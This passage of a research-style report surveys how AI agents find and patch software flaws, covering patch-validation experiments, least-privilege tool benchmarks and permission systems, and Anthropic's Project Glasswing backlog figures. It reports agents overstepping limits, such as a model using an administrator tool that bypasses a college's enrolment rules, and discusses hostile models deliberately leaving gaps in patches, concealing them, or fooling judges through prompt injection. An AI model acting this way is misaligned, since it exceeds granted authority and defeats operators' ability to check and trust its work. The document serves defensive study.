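A cap on time or model use can also stop good work. Team Atlanta gave its system 30 minutes to patch each flaw, but building Wireshark took most of that time, so the system failed to repair a flaw that one of its agents could repair in later tests. Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly, one of several faults that held its system back.

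*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) found that failed runs tend to use more tokens than successful ones, and GPT-5.5's failures used more than twice as many. Stopping long runs would therefore save a lot of money, but Sol would have missed the 43 flaws it found in its last million tokens per part. AISI recommends plotting the cost per success against the token budget. This cost usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to runs that would never succeed. Operators using an untrusted model should include review time in that cost. They could also stop an agent when its recent reports are mostly wrong, which would have ended Grok's search early and let Sol continue.

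### What planted flaws leave out

Planting flaws lets organisers measure how many a system misses, which is usually impossible with real software, but planted flaws may not resemble real ones. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, drawing on past flaws, and a few were artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag". A system that finds 86% of these flaws would not necessarily find 86% of the unknown flaws in a bank's software.

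People had also done much of the preparation. The scored projects already had build scripts and test programs, and the organisers did not score five tasks that lacked test programs. A company with an old, badly documented program would first have to get it to build, which may require downloads that nobody has listed. The final therefore shows that a closed network is enough once somebody has prepared the software, but not that an agent could prepare it without the internet.

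Nobody installed the patches on a server with live users either, so a patch that slowed a hospital's records system or broke an unusual customer's software would have caused no outage in the competition. The systems also didn't have to schedule restarts or decide whether a repair was urgent enough to risk disrupting people's work.

The final also had no opponent trying to turn the systems against their owners. Each system worked separately on the organisers' tasks, using public code with no customer data or company passwords to steal. The scoring measured how well the systems found and repaired flaws, but did not test whether a model would misuse its access if it had a reason to, so a model could have come first and still be unsafe to connect to a live network.

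## Experiments on whether patches can be checked

A patch is harder to check than a crashing input because it has to keep any input from triggering the flaw and leave the rest of the program working.

Most patching systems automatically check a patch by building the patched program, replaying the crashing input to see whether it still crashes the program, and running the project's existing tests. Researchers call a patch that passes all three checks "plausible" rather than correct. *PatchIsland* explains that a plausible patch may have stopped the crash by removing an important function. The existing tests will catch this only if one of them uses the function, and the developers usually wrote those tests before they knew about the flaw.

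### What human reviewers found

Zhang and colleagues measured how much these checks miss, using the 63 flaws that organisers had planted for the final of the AI Cyber Challenge. They gave each flaw to two agents: Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from the winning team's system. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The researchers supplied a crashing input and a crash report for each flaw, so the agents didn't have to find the flaws themselves. Each agent had three runs per flaw, and two people independently reviewed the patches that passed the automatic checks.

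Claude Code got patches past the automatic checks for 53 flaws, and the reviewers judged 20 of them wrong (37.7%). For MultiRetrieval, they judged 26 of 57 wrong (45.6%). These totals appear to count flaws rather than patches, since subtracting the wrong ones leaves 33 and 31, the numbers of flaws that the agents repaired correctly in at least one run. A company that installed the first plausible patch might therefore get worse results than these.

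By the same figures, the automatic checks usually accepted a wrong patch when Claude Code or MultiRetrieval failed to repair a flaw. Claude Code never correctly repaired 30 of the 63 flaws, and the checks accepted a wrong patch for 20 of those. MultiRetrieval never correctly repaired 32, and the checks accepted a wrong patch for 26 of them.

One of the wrong patches was for Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are entries that point to another file or folder. The planted flaw let a malicious archive use these links to disguise a path outside the folder where the user was unpacking it. A correct patch would check where each link leads without changing it. The agent's patch changed the links' relative paths to absolute ones.

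Suppose an archive contains a folder called `v2` and a link called `current` that points to `v2`. The link should work anywhere, as long as the two stay together. If Ana unpacks the archive in `/home/ana/app`, the patched library makes the link point to `/home/ana/app/v2`. This works at first, but the link breaks when she moves the `app` folder or copies it to another computer. The patch makes the malicious archive harmless and passes the existing tests, so the automatic checks accept it even though it may break somebody's software weeks later.

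Other patches failed in different ways. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, agents often capped the number of repetitions without fixing what kept the loop going. A patch to the image library libavif produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. Another patch removed an instruction that freed memory, so the program leaked it. Some patches blocked the crashing input's route to the flaw but left other routes open.

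These patches cost $341 in model fees and took two person-weeks to review. If that means 80 hours at $200 an hour, the review cost $16,000, or about 47 times as much as the patches. Reviewers spent about 44 minutes on each of the 110 results, which is probably less than an engineer would need to write many of the patches from scratch. Delegating the work could therefore still save time, but far less than one would expect from the model fees alone. The reviewers also had the organisers' data on each flaw, whereas a maintainer dealing with a new flaw would first have to work out its cause.

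People make mistakes in patches too. *Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found about 12% of security patches were defective, including about 7% that didn't fully fix the flaw and 5% that introduced a new one. *ARVO* (2026), a collection of past flaws in open-source software, identifies the change that fixed each flaw. In a manual check, about 10% of these identifications were wrong, mostly because the change had stopped the crash without fixing its cause.

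### Tests that developers wrote later

When developers repair a flaw, they often add a test that describes what the program should now do. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used these tests to judge patches from three AI systems. Its dataset contains 209 flaws from 20 projects. Of the patches that stopped the crash and passed the older tests, over 40% failed the developers' new ones.

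One flaw was in `range()`, a function in the programming language PHP that lists the values between two endpoints. The function gave each endpoint a number for its type and added the two numbers to check whether both endpoints were text. Ordinary text counted as 6, so a total of 12 was supposed to mean that both were text. But in the call `range(9.9, '0')`, 9.9 counted as 5 and the digit in quotes as 7, which also makes 12. PHP then tried to read 9.9 as text and crashed.

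The developers corrected the condition so that PHP treats mixed endpoints as numbers. The AI system left the condition unchanged and added a check just before the point of the crash. The check stops with an error message if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches prevent the crash and pass all the old tests. The developers' new test also requires the call to return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, but with the AI system's patch the call returns an error.

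That patch did make PHP safer, so failing a new test doesn't always mean that a program is still open to attack. The new tests can also reflect a developer's preferences about how to fix a flaw. But they seem to be a good guide to quality, since Yu and colleagues found that over 70% of the patches that passed them were equivalent to the developers' own. Their main drawback is that they usually don't exist until somebody has repaired the flaw.

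### More inputs and a comparison of outputs

Newer models write better patches. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes tests of ten newer agent set-ups on the 63 competition flaws. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose agents with the best models now repair those flaws well, and that the choice of model matters more than the software around it.

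Shen and colleagues built a harder test from 213 flaws in 32 C and C++ projects. They chose flaws whose proper repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent can't find the right place just by reading the report. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches nearly matched the developers' published ones, perhaps because the models had seen those patches in training. The researchers therefore moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code.

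They also added stronger checks. For each flaw, they ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each to collect related crashing inputs and harmless ones. A patch had to stop all the crashes, cause no memory errors on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests. Its outputs on the harmless inputs also had to match those of a correct patch the researchers had prepared by hand.

Across eleven agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed every check. The best agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the table converts its percentages into numbers of flaws. The researchers also reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that about 7% of Codex's left part of the flaw in place, which suggests that Codex fully repaired about 117 flaws. The table's last column assumes that the checks never rejected a correct patch.

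| Checks | Flaws with an accepted patch | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The original crashing input | 207 | 90 |
| Related crashing inputs as well | 174 | 57 |
| Project tests and memory errors on harmless inputs as well | 144 | 27 |
| Comparison of outputs as well | 126 | 9 |

Each check caught bad patches that the earlier ones had missed. The most common failure was a patch that protected only one route to the flaw, and the related crashing inputs exposed these. The comparison of outputs rejected 18 Codex patches that had passed every other check, and inspection showed that none of them had properly fixed the flaw. In a library for 3D models, Claude Code prevented a memory error by rewriting a loop, but the rewrite also changed the number of faces in the returned model.

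These flaws were difficult by design, so agents would probably make fewer mistakes in ordinary work. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased Codex's success rate only slightly, from 59.2% to 61.5%. Judging agents only by whether their patches stop the original crash could also lead a company to choose the wrong one. GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness ranked fourth of the eleven by that measure, with 96.2%, but eighth once all the checks applied.

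Comparing outputs requires a correct patch, and a company that already had one wouldn't need the agent's patch. The company could instead compare the patched program with the old version, but a good patch often has to change what the program does. In the PHP example, the old version crashed on `range(9.9, '0')`, so there would be no output to compare.

Comparing a patch with a reference patch can direct reviewers to suspicious patches, but it often won't settle whether a patch is acceptable. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports on 877 patches for ordinary bugs that had passed a benchmark's tests. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. Comparing the patched programs with the developers' versions flagged 260, most of which the tests had missed. Reviewers examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but they couldn't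 decide about the other 51.

### Attacking the patch

Another way to check a patch is to attack it. In *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes an attack on a known flaw and another writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then tries to get around the patch. If it succeeds, the second agent has to block the new attack as well, and this can continue for up to four rounds.

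In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent found a way around a patch that had already blocked the first attack. The researchers also wrote a separate set of attacks that the agents never saw. Patches from a single attempt blocked 78.1% of these on average, and patches from the full process blocked 84.7%. The full process raised the average cost per flaw from $0.45 to $2.09, which is still far less than the cost of an engineer's time.

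The main example is a flaw that people had failed to fix properly. Plexus-utils, a Java library, could unpack files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 its developers added a check that each file's path begins with the path of that folder. If the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the check rejects `/tmp/x/escape.txt` but accepts `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which is in a different folder but begins with the same characters. The developers closed the gap more than nine years later by requiring a slash after the folder's name.

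An attack that gets around a patch is as easy to check as any crashing input, so operators can use it without trusting the agent that found it. Operators learn much less when the agent finds no attack. In the first round, the agent got around 41% of the patches it attacked. Among the patches that went on to later rounds, the rates were 37%, 53% and 50%, although only eight runs reached the last round. In four runs, the agent was still finding new attacks when the rounds ran out. Showing that no flaw remains would take a formal proof, not just many failed attacks.

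Fuzzing a patched program applies the same idea but takes fewer resources. One competition team, Shellphish, fuzzed each patch for five minutes before submitting it, and all 11 of its scored patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues don't attribute this result to fuzzing alone, since the team also filtered its patches strictly and may have patched easier flaws. Fuzzing mostly finds crashes, and would probably miss a broken link in an archive or the wrong colours in an image.

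### A second model as judge

A language model can also read a patch and look for mistakes. Three of the competition teams used models this way. Unlike a fuzzer, a model can consider what the developers probably intended, but somebody may still have to check its verdict. *Learning From Developers* (2026) tested a system that reviews changes to Linux. When the system was given rules drawn from developers' past work, 65% of the problems it reported matched real ones, compared with 55% without the rules. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real problems that nobody had found yet.

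Those figures don't show how many bad patches the system missed, which matters more if the judge approves patches automatically. A judge also reads text that the patch's author wrote, so a hostile author could try to win its approval with prompt injection or a persuasive comment, neither of which would affect a fuzzer. It therefore seems better to let a second model reject patches or send them to a person than to let its approval replace other checks.

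Expert review is more dependable but slow. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) says that a reviewer has to work out the cause of the flaw and then judge whether the patch addresses that cause, and that this is too laborious for the current backlog.

### Honest mistakes and sabotage

In these experiments, the researchers told the agents to repair the flaws and treated wrong patches as mistakes. Tests catch some mistakes by chance, but an author who wants a bad patch to pass can look for behaviour that no test covers. The experiments may therefore understate how often a hostile author would succeed.

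A deliberate gap could also look like an honest mistake. The developers of plexus-utils were trying to fix their library, and their mistake survived for nine years. If a model wrote the same faulty check on purpose, a reviewer who noticed the problem could not tell whether it was sabotage. Sabotage could also do more harm than an honest mistake, which usually leaves the old flaw open or breaks a feature. A saboteur could add a new vulnerability and tell an attacker about it.

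Results for one model may not apply to another, even when both are trying to help. In the *P2Patch* experiments, people reviewed each patch that had passed the automatic checks. On the same 101 flaws, they rejected one patch by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 by GPT-5.6-luna. A company that had tested its checks only with the first model would have greatly underestimated how many of the second model's bad patches would pass them.

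Iranmanesh and colleagues guarded against some ways of cheating. The harness restores any attacks that the patching agent deletes or weakens, and it undoes any damage the attacking agent does to the program to create an easy target. If an attack fails to run, for example because the program no longer builds, the harness doesn't count it as blocked. These protections would be useful with any untrusted model. But the same model played both roles, so a hostile one could leave a gap in the patch and then fail to report it. Using a different model or a fuzzer as the attacker would be safer.

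The earlier illustration of expected losses assumed that a harmful result had a 5% chance of passing the check. That looks far too low for the three usual checks, which accepted wrong patches for 20 of the 30 flaws that Claude Code failed to repair. The agent had several attempts at each flaw, but it was not told to deceive anyone. If a hostile patch also passed two times in three, the expected loss from the sealed job would rise from $600 to about $6,800. Leaving the flaw unrepaired would cost only $5,000 in the same illustration, so the job would no longer be worth doing.

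The full set of checks in *PatchBench* accepted wrong patches for only 9 of the 96 flaws that Codex failed to repair. If the checks worked as well against a hostile author, the expected loss would fall to about $1,000, but they need a correct patch to compare with.

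## Experiments on giving agents fewer permissions

Even a perfect check of a patch would not reveal what else the agent did while writing it. Operators can limit the possible harm by giving the agent fewer permissions. The need for such limits depends on whether agents use only the access a task requires when they have more. Enforcing the limits also prevents agents from finishing some of their work.

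### Choosing between ordinary and powerful tools

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* took its figure of six agents out of eleven from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark in that earlier paper, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and computer infrastructure. In each scenario, an agent receives a request, three ordinary tools and three tools with more power than the task needs, such as tools that use administrator rights, skip an approval step or affect many users at once. Two language models and human reviewers checked that every tool could do the whole job alone, so an agent never needs a powerful one.

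The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a server being down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The powerful tools work immediately. An agent has five turns, and the benchmark counts a violation if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. A small model, Qwen3-4B, tried an ordinary enrolment tool and got an error message with an instruction to retry. Instead, it switched to an administrator's tool that bypasses the college's enrolment rules. The student ends up on the course either way, so checking the result would not reveal anything wrong.

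Six of the eleven models committed violations in more than 30% of scenarios: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, MiniMax-M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-v3.2. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Better models have appeared since, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

The errors caused most of the violations. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool too early in 53 scenarios. It did so immediately in 5, after one error in 13, and after two errors in 35. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models, and also ran three small models with the errors switched off. Without errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios. With errors, its violation rate was 56.6%. The six-of-eleven figure therefore mostly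 reflects how agents react to errors.

The benchmark also does not count a violation when an agent tries each ordinary tool once, gets three errors and then uses a powerful tool, although a retry would have worked. When Parkinson and colleagues included these cases, they found that Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool in 87.3% of scenarios, compared with a violation rate of 18.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one in 7.9%. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, but someone then has to tell the model to try again, so it finished only 19.9% of the tasks.

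### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which is to instruct the agent to use the tool with the fewest permissions and to retry before moving to a more powerful one. They found that the instruction helped, but less so as errors accumulated.

Parkinson and colleagues tested the same instruction and also tried labelling each tool with its privilege level. Each label gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10, but the agent could ignore it. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which had the largest increase in tasks finished without a powerful tool.

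| Help given to the agent | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels halved the violation rate, but mostly because the agent tried the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. With DeepSeek-v3.2, labels cut violations from 18.6% to 5.7%, while the share of scenarios in which the agent used any powerful tool rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. The instruction probably did more than the labels because it told the agent to retry.

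The content of the labels mattered. When the researchers added each tool's response time in the same format, violations did not fall significantly on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 they rose to 30.7%. On two small models, labels kept most of their effect when 30% of the label values were random. Operators can therefore tolerate some labelling mistakes, but an attacker who could edit the labels might steer the agent towards a dangerous tool.

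The labels in this experiment perfectly separated ordinary tools from powerful ones, but real permissions cannot always be separated this way. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes tasks for which either of two permissions is enough and neither includes the other. Microsoft rates both permissions at the same level, so a label based on that rating would not help an agent choose between them.

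Extra training changed behaviour more than instructions did. Yang and colleagues trained small models on similar scenarios, rewarding them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalising them for using a powerful one too soon. This cut Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 64.9% to 27.0% and barely changed its scores on general tests. Ordinary safety training raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful requests from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its violation rate also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. The requests in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful ones does not teach it which tools to use.

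Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model in working terminals, where its commands had real effects inside a container. Training reduced the share of attempts in which the model finished its task but used more authority than necessary from 4.56% to 0.79%. The share that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. These figures come from the best of three training runs, and on a smaller set of tasks the other two reached about 86%. Tu and Tu recommend using such training alongside permission checks and sandboxes. That seems right, because operators who don't trust a model can't rely on it to use only the authority it needs.

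An agent can overstep without meaning any harm. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list the actions that are off limits, so the agent has to infer them. A user who asks an agent to tidy up probably has certain files in mind, but the agent may delete others.

### Rules for each tool call

If agents don't reliably limit themselves, other software has to do it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that keeps a list of the tool calls an agent may make. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Progent handles the request in four steps:

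1. A language model reads the request and the tool descriptions, and writes the first rules. At this stage they allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. An ordinary program compares each tool call, including its arguments, with the rules. It blocks anything they don't allow.
3. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted on the messaging service Slack. The language model proposes new rules that let the agent read emails and post messages.
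4. A solver, which is a program for logical problems, works out whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they wouldn't, they take effect at once. If they would, the system asks for approval.

After the approval, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the rules automatically narrow so that the agent can post only to that person. If one of the recent emails contained a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, it might fool the agent and even the model that writes the rules. But sending email would require a new permission, so the solver would flag the change and the user could refuse it.

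Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on two sets of prompt-injection tests. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, messaging and office work, the share fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as they did without Progent.

Those figures are for a careless user who approves every request. With a careful person reviewing the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, which reduced the attack success rate to 2.5% without any later updates. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% with it.

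Checking the arguments of tool calls was important. An earlier defence, which hid whole tools that a model judged unnecessary, stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate work because it could only allow a tool completely or not at all.

Progent can't prevent harm from actions that its rules allow. For example, an attacker might persuade an agent that books travel to choose one suitable hotel over another. The researchers left two attacks of this kind out of their tests.

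### Permissions that services already define

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permission groups into which services such as Gmail and Dropbox already sort their functions, rather than having a language model write the rules. It works out which groups include others and treats the broader ones as more sensitive. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make, and an optimisation program finds the least sensitive set of groups that covers them. MiniScope asks the user for any of these permissions they have not already granted. It checks every call, and it adds the user's credentials itself so that the agent never holds them.

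This added 1% to 6% to the running time, not counting the time users took to answer. When the researchers had language models choose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest sufficient set in only 70% to 83% of cases, and choosing could take longer than the task itself. Granting too few permissions stops legitimate work, but the commercial models more often granted too many.

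Companies also request more permissions than they need. The researchers found six official connections between chatbots and other services that did this. ChatGPT's connection to Gmail requested permissions covering 50 functions, although its advertised features needed only 32.

Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, delay and requests for approval, so their results can't be compared with Progent's record against attacks. MiniScope's limits are also coarser than Progent's. An agent with permission to post on Slack can usually message anyone in the workspace, and a prompt injection could exploit that. The researchers chose broad permission groups because asking about every recipient might lead users to approve requests without reading them.

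### The cost of limits on a shell

The tests closest to defensive work are in *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which gave twelve models a real shell and 89 programming and system tasks, then removed permissions in two steps. The agent first lost root, the account with full control of a Linux machine. It then also lost the right to change files outside a small workspace or to contact any address not on an allowlist. The operating system enforced these limits on every program the agent started.

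Under the full restrictions, all twelve models' success rates fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their running costs rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. The table shows two models that the restrictions affected very differently. Its costs are for one attempt at all 89 tasks.

| Model | Tasks finished with no limits | Without root | With all limits | Cost with no limits | Cost with all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
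| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |

For both models, losing root caused most of the drop in score. Adding the network and file limits lowered Luna's score by less than 3 more points and didn't lower Grok's. Some tasks that failed without root might also have failed without open internet access, so removing root first could hide part of the effect of the network limits. Still, an operator might do better to let an agent keep root inside a disposable virtual machine and restrict its network connection instead.

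Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the full restrictions. These could account for up to 7.9 points of a model's drop in score, which is more than Grok's total drop but less than half of Luna's. In another 32 tasks, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked and the researchers had to find a different one, which the agents often failed to do.

Agents that failed because of the limits rarely stopped early. They mostly kept going until time ran out or submitted a wrong solution. Wrong solutions add to the work of checking, which is already a large part of the work of patching. The agents learned of the limits only through ordinary error messages, so operators might save some of this effort by describing the limits at the start.

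Operators also need to know how often a security system refuses something it should allow, since a system that refused everything would stop every attack. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposes measuring this with an "over-block rate", the share of tasks needing authorization that fail because the system never offers the agent a tool it legitimately needs.

### Asking people to approve

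Permissions that suit one task are often wrong for the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding agent connected to the code-sharing site GitHub. One common kind of access token lets the agent use about 40 tools in every project its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can change things. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project. A narrower token would be safer, but the user may next ask the agent to repair a failed build, which requires changing code. The user can therefore either grant too much at the start or keep answering requests for more permissions.

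Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use to estimate how often MiniScope would ask users for confirmation. The simulated users had to confirm something for between 18% and 60% of the tasks they gave the agent, depending on how cautious the user was. Asking about groups of functions instead of single functions cut the number of confirmations to a quarter for one simulated user. But simulated users don't get tired, so these figures don't measure how carefully people would answer the requests.

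Real users often answer permission requests carelessly, as Anthropic found with its coding tool. According to Tu and Tu, Anthropic then built a mode in which a classifier, a model that labels actions acceptable or unacceptable, makes most of these decisions. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Outside researchers measured miss rates of up to 81%, and 36.8% of the actions in their tests never reached the classifier. A classifier doesn't get tired, but at those rates it can't be the only protection for a live server.

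Progent needs human approval much less often. In its tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes required approval, and the system applied the rest automatically. Even a user who approved every request was fairly safe, because the rules were already narrow. Approving everything would be much more dangerous if approval were the only barrier.

### From office tools to defensive work

Most of these experiments use office tasks and tools with clearly defined arguments. A rule about email can name the permitted recipient, and a program can check the name. A shell tool usually takes one argument, the text of a command. A rule might let an agent run `make`, a standard program for building software. But `make` runs whatever commands the project's build file contains, so an agent that can edit that file can run any command. Progent's low attack rates are therefore unlikely to carry over to an agent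 that repairs code through a shell.

Operating-system limits carry over much better, because they also apply to any process that `make` starts. The losses that Davidovich and colleagues measured are a reasonable first estimate of how much restrictions would hurt an agent that builds and tests patches. The estimate may not apply to an agent that searches for flaws, since agents in the AI Cyber Challenge and the Windows study got good results with almost no internet access, although people had prepared the software beforehand.

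Agents' reactions to errors are a greater concern in security work than in office work because builds break and most attempts to crash a program fail. If an agent responds to failure by seeking more permissions, it will have many occasions to do so during a long search for bugs. Telling it to retry may not help much, because the errors in ToolPrivBench always disappeared on the second attempt, while retrying usually doesn't fix a broken build.

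Researchers have begun to adapt permission systems to coding agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes one that sets an upper limit on an agent's permissions before the agent has read any of the project's files, so instructions hidden in those files can't raise it. The same limit applies to any helper agents. Setting the limit requires predicting what the whole task will need, which is difficult for a job like the libwebp repair, where the needs become clear only gradually.

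Another approach is to test which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project, which an attacker could use to request excessive permissions. The paper's system removes one permission at a time and reruns the task in a sandbox. If the result still passes its tests, the task did not need that permission, and the system flags the file as suspicious.

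A company could use the same method to find which permissions are needed for a job it repeats often, such as checking whether each new version of a library still crashes on a known file. It could run the job many times on a copy, remove every permission that made no difference, and allow only the rest. It has no such runs to learn from when an agent responds to a live intrusion, because the attacker may do something new and nobody can rerun the response to see which permissions it needed.

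## Defensive programmes in use: the access they give and where the work stalls

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives organisations that maintain important software access to its strongest models so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers do. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also runs its own searches for flaws in open-source software and publishes counts of what happens to the findings. By those counts, the models report flaws much faster than people can check and repair them.

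### What Glasswing provides

About 50 organisations initially had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Split equally, that would be up to $2 million each, about fifteen times what a finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge could spend. Anthropic expected partners to search code for flaws, test compiled programs and stage attacks on their own systems.

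In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. In October, Anthropic said it would move the existing partners into a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

These rules mostly govern who may use the model. The harness and the sandbox have to limit what the model can reach. Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* is free software based on the partners' experience, and its agents look for flaws, sort the findings and write patches. Its documentation describes gVisor isolation and an allowlist of outside connections for every agent. The AI Cyber Challenge final used a similar arrangement.

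A security agent may need more than source code. In the talk *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code*, Anthropic engineer Yan (2026) says it also needs information about the surrounding system and a safe place to run tests. The system information helps the agent judge whether an attacker could reach a flaw, but it would also help an attacker who stole it.

When Anthropic uses a model to search open-source software for flaws, one of six outside security firms usually tries to reproduce a finding and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real and nobody has fixed it, the project's maintainers get a detailed report, sometimes with a suggested patch, and decide what to change. The model doesn't need edit access to the project, so a bad report can waste people's time but can't break software unless a maintainer acts on it.

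### Where the findings pile up

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from that day, reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them, confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, of which 75 had been patched. Another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported.

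The latest figures cover flaws of every severity, so the baseline must too. The table's May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by* (2026), and its November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
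| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if they received no more. The backlog is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because some reports are wrong and maintainers will choose not to fix some flaws.

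Reports also get stuck before they reach maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of those had gone to a maintainer. Some of the others were duplicates, but according to Anthropic, many were real flaws that nobody had yet had the capacity to report.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: many maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before Anthropic publishes a flaw, Anthropic was probably missing some patches, and the maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days for anything reported by 22 May ended by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches in November were for those 1,596 early reports, they would cover only 39% of them.

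Maintainer overload is a better explanation. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and high- and critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Uncounted patches may account for part of the gap, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, doubts even the figure of 629. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his count of the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. The ledger marked only 217 of the remaining 5,276 as fixed.

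The gap between the two records has also grown. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis from about two months earlier, reported 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. The dashboard has since gained 208 patches and the ledger 15. The ledger withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which might explain some of the difference. Anthropic had not replied to the magazine's questions when the article came out.

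Garrity also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This difference makes the backlog harder to manage, because maintainers with many reports and little time need to know which to read first.

### Firms that repair their own code

More encouragingly, Anthropic's May update reports that customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Security in its first three weeks. The product searches a customer's code and suggests patches. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that was worse than Mythos Preview at finding the most sophisticated flaws.

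Anthropic's explanation is that companies were repairing their own code, while open-source patches usually depend on volunteers and a slow process of private disclosure. This is plausible, because an engineer at a company can read a finding and change the code the same afternoon, without waiting for an outside firm to report it.

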